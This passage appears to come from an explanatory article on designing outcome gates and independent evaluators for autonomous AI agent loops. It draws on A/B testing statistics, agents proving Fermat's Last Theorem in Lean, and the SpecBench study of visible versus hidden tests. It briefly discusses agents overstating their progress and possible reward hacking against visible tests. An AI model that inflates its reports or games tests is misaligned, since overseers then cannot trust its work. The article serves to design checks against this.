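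Park and Choi based their full design on the web service that prompted their experiment. The evaluator is a separate program with its own schedule. It never reads the agent's transcript, so an optimistic summary cannot influence it. One cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Read the last rejection. If the previous cycle failed, the agent must read the rejection file before it does anything else.
2. Measure the current state. The agent reads the record of user arrivals and works out how many days the numbers have been flat.
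3. Do the work. The agent can review the results, but its approval does not close the cycle.
4. Record the results. The harness adds new entries to the end of a log and never overwrites old ones.
5. Check the outcome. The evaluator uses its own tools to read the database, the web analytics and the history of code changes.
6. Accept or reject. If the outcome measures are at zero and the cycle left no evidence of real work, such as a code change or a live web page, the evaluator writes a rejection file for the next cycle.

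After a set number of days without movement, a stricter mode automatically fails any cycle that only produces analysis or rewords a policy. To pass, a cycle must launch a real way of attracting users, improve the product in a way that holds up against profiles of outside users, or escalate a yes-or-no decision.

This design is more lenient than the experiment's gate because even its stricter mode can accept actions instead of results. A loop could therefore satisfy every rule for weeks while signups stay flat. Some leniency is hard to avoid when a new page needs weeks to attract visitors. A team could limit the risk by accepting such work provisionally and reviewing it if the outcome has not improved by a set date.

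Park and Choi tested only part of the design against an alternative:

| Part | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Accepting a change only if the outcome improved, and undoing the rest | Yes, in runs of six cycles |
| Telling the agent about the rejection | Only in combination with the gate |
| Append-only records and handoff through files | No |
| A stricter mode after a period without movement | No |
| Regular reviews in which the agent attacks its own assumptions | No |
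| Automatic restarts of stalled sessions | No |

Existing products can handle scheduling and restarts, but each team has to decide which outcomes count as progress for its service. Park and Choi consider a separate evaluator unnecessary for short, one-off tasks and for tasks whose completion is visible in the text.

### How often plausible ideas fail

An outcome gate is worth the expense only if plausible changes often fail. The best evidence comes from online controlled experiments, or A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows some visitors the old version and others the new one. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected published estimates of how many ideas improved the measure that mattered most to the organisation:

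| Source | Ideas that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

These figures are rough because companies count successes differently. The Airbnb figure covers 250 ideas for improving search, of which 20 succeeded, according to an interview with Kohavi by AB Tasty, which sells testing software. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) cautions that such figures cover a tiny subset of the ideas companies implement, probably those that suit experiments. Teams may also test more when they are unsure. In their 2009 paper on Microsoft, Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge this bias but note that Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%.

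A high failure rate matters more when experts can't predict which ideas will work. Kohavi and colleagues described eight finished experiments to Microsoft staff and asked whether the first version had won, the second had won, or there was no significant difference. More than 200 people answered, and none got the six correct answers needed to win a shirt. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, while random guessing would average 2.7. The organisers chose the eight experiments, perhaps because the results were surprising, so the survey may understate how well people predict ordinary ones.

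Expert judgment can also block good ideas. An engineer at Amazon built a prototype that recommended products based on a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice-president thought it would distract people from paying, and the engineer was told to stop. The engineer ran an experiment anyway, and the feature proved highly beneficial.

None of these figures measures how well current AI models predict experiments. A model with access to a company's past results might predict them better than the company's staff do. Without evidence that it does, its judgment that a new page looks better is a weak reason to keep the page.

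### Formal proofs as the favourable case

In mathematics, an outside check can decide whether to accept a change with almost no delay or noise. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own language and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, however confident the agent was.

Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. They used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could work on different statements at the same time.

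The agents sometimes misjudged their progress, but this did not affect the verdicts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the morning of day 5, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

Lean did not guarantee progress, however, because a checker can confirm that a theorem is true without showing whether it helps reach the goal. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Prove2Me helped by recording which theorems the final proof depended on, so agents could choose what to prove next.

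Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone accidentally states Fermat's Last Theorem for whole numbers n greater than 2 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. In Anthropic's project, people wrote the one-line goal statement, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and usually checked one another's before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. A false statement would have wasted effort, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

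More can go wrong when a model also writes the goal. AxiomProver, a tool from Axiom Math, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Lean can check the proof but not the translation, so someone who understands the problem needs to read the formal statement and its definitions. That is much less work than reading 13 million lines, but the advantage shrinks if the statement is long, as a full specification of a computer program would be.

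The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Anthropic used two independent external checkers as well as Lean, so its result depends less on any one program.

### When the measure is too narrow

Most outcomes are harder to define than a valid proof. In the signup experiment, for example, a gate that counted only signups would always accept a change that removed email verification, even if the extra accounts were worthless.

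One reply is to use several measures. Microsoft did this when its marketing team proposed adding three offers to the MSN home page, which it expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. The idea looked good on advertising revenue alone, but Kohavi and colleagues describe how Microsoft also put a price on lost page views and clicks. It valued a click both by what other Microsoft sites considered it worth and by what the same traffic would cost to buy from search engines. The lost clicks cost more than the advertisements were expected to earn, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

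A gate needs one main measure and a few limits, all chosen before the test, because checking many measures produces false alarms. Most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of measures for each experiment (acolyer, 2017, *A dirty dozen*). If a change has no effect and each of 200 measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear to move. People can still use the other measures to investigate the result.

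A signup service could count only people who confirm their email address and return within a week. This would exclude many worthless accounts but delay every decision on a change by at least a week. *The Verification Horizon* points out that people often can't state everything they want until a bad result reveals an omission, so this measure could still miss something. Somebody should read a sample of the accepted changes and revise the measure when it rewards the wrong thing.

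### When the agent can see the tests

For software, the outcome measure is often a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's program, using 30 tasks that ranged from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent received a specification, starter code and visible tests that each covered one feature. A second set of tests, hidden from the agent, combined the same features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test could require all three in one query.

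The hidden tests added no new requirements, and for every task a reference program passed both sets. The researchers then calculated

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but large gaps were more common on longer tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

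The gap is better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that agents tried to cheat. Zhao and colleagues call it "reward hacking", a term that suggests agents exploited the tests, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Combining features is also harder than building each one separately, so a gap could appear even without exploits.

Keeping the version with the best visible score did not solve the problem. This strategy produced the largest gap of the three tested with Codex, though a different strategy did worse with OpenCode, another coding agent. Running the loop longer did not reliably close the gap either.

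Adding visible tests of combined features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on a compiler task, and barely changed on several others. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but lacks the right feedback.

Hidden tests can also help, but the final assessment still needs a separate set of tests that the gate has never used. Even a small gap between visible and hidden test scores does not prove that a program is correct, because the hidden tests also cover only some of its possible uses.

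### Groundwork and temporary setbacks

A gate that requires every change to improve the outcome will reject useful preparation. Suppose a site gets 100 signups a week and an agent plans to replace its signup system in three steps. The first has no effect, the second lowers weekly signups by 5 while an old feature is missing, and the third raises them by 20. The finished work would bring the total to 115, but the gate would reject the first step. It would also reject routine maintenance, such as code cleanup.

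Similarly, on day 7 of the Fermat project, the number of proved theorems in the final theorem's tree fell because the agents had rearranged the tree, although they had lost no work. A gate that required this number to rise would have blocked the rearrangement.

Park and Choi suggest applying the strictest rules only after a long period without progress, so that analysis and groundwork can pass at other times. Nobody has tested how long that period should be. If it is too short, the gate will block necessary preparation, and if it is too long, an agent can spend weeks on analysis that never leads to progress.

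The harness could also let the agent complete all three steps on a separate copy of the site, then evaluate their combined effect. This protects users from the temporary loss, but a large gain from one step can hide the harm done by another. For maintenance, the gate could require only that the outcome does not get noticeably worse.

### Late and noisy results

On a live website, a single verdict can take months. To find the number of visitors each version needs, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer use a rounded form of the formula that Zeng and colleagues applied to runs:

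n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. As before, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If 3.7% of visitors sign up and the team wants to detect a one-tenth increase in that rate, each version needs 41,642 visitors. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would need 83 days to test one change.

Smaller tests can be misleading. In one published test, 3 of 82 visitors signed up on the old page and 12 of 75 on the new one, an apparent increase of 337%. A gate that compared only the rates would accept the new page. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer estimate a 63% chance that such a result is a false positive, even assuming that one in three ideas works.

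An outcome gate on a real site can also have a mirage rate above zero because test results are noisy. If 10% of ideas work and every test has enough visitors, 22% of the statistically significant improvements will be false. If a third of ideas work, about 6% will be false. This calculation assumes that failed ideas have no effect, but harmful changes would pass less often.

The old and new versions also have to run at the same time. In a two-week experiment on a Microsoft property site, the new version's click rate was 2.06% higher than the old version's. Comparing the new version's second week with the old version's first week would have shown an apparent gain of 11.38%, mostly because of outside changes between the weeks.

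Park and Choi propose a gate that uses confidence intervals to handle noise, but they have not tested it. The gate calculates a 95% interval for the difference in results, the new version minus the old. It accepts the change if the whole interval is above zero, rejects it if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise makes no decision. Suppose each version of a page has 10,000 visitors, and 500 sign up on the old page and 560 on the new one. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.02 to 1.22, so the gate makes no decision. If the rates stay the same with 20,000 visitors per version, the interval narrows to about 0.16 to 1.04 and the gate accepts the change.

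Checking the interval every day and stopping as soon as it excludes zero would let through more false improvements, so the team should fix the number of checks in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. The team also needs a default for changes still undecided when the test ends. Keeping the old version is reasonable when the change is a new headline, but the team may want to keep a security fix unless the data show serious harm.
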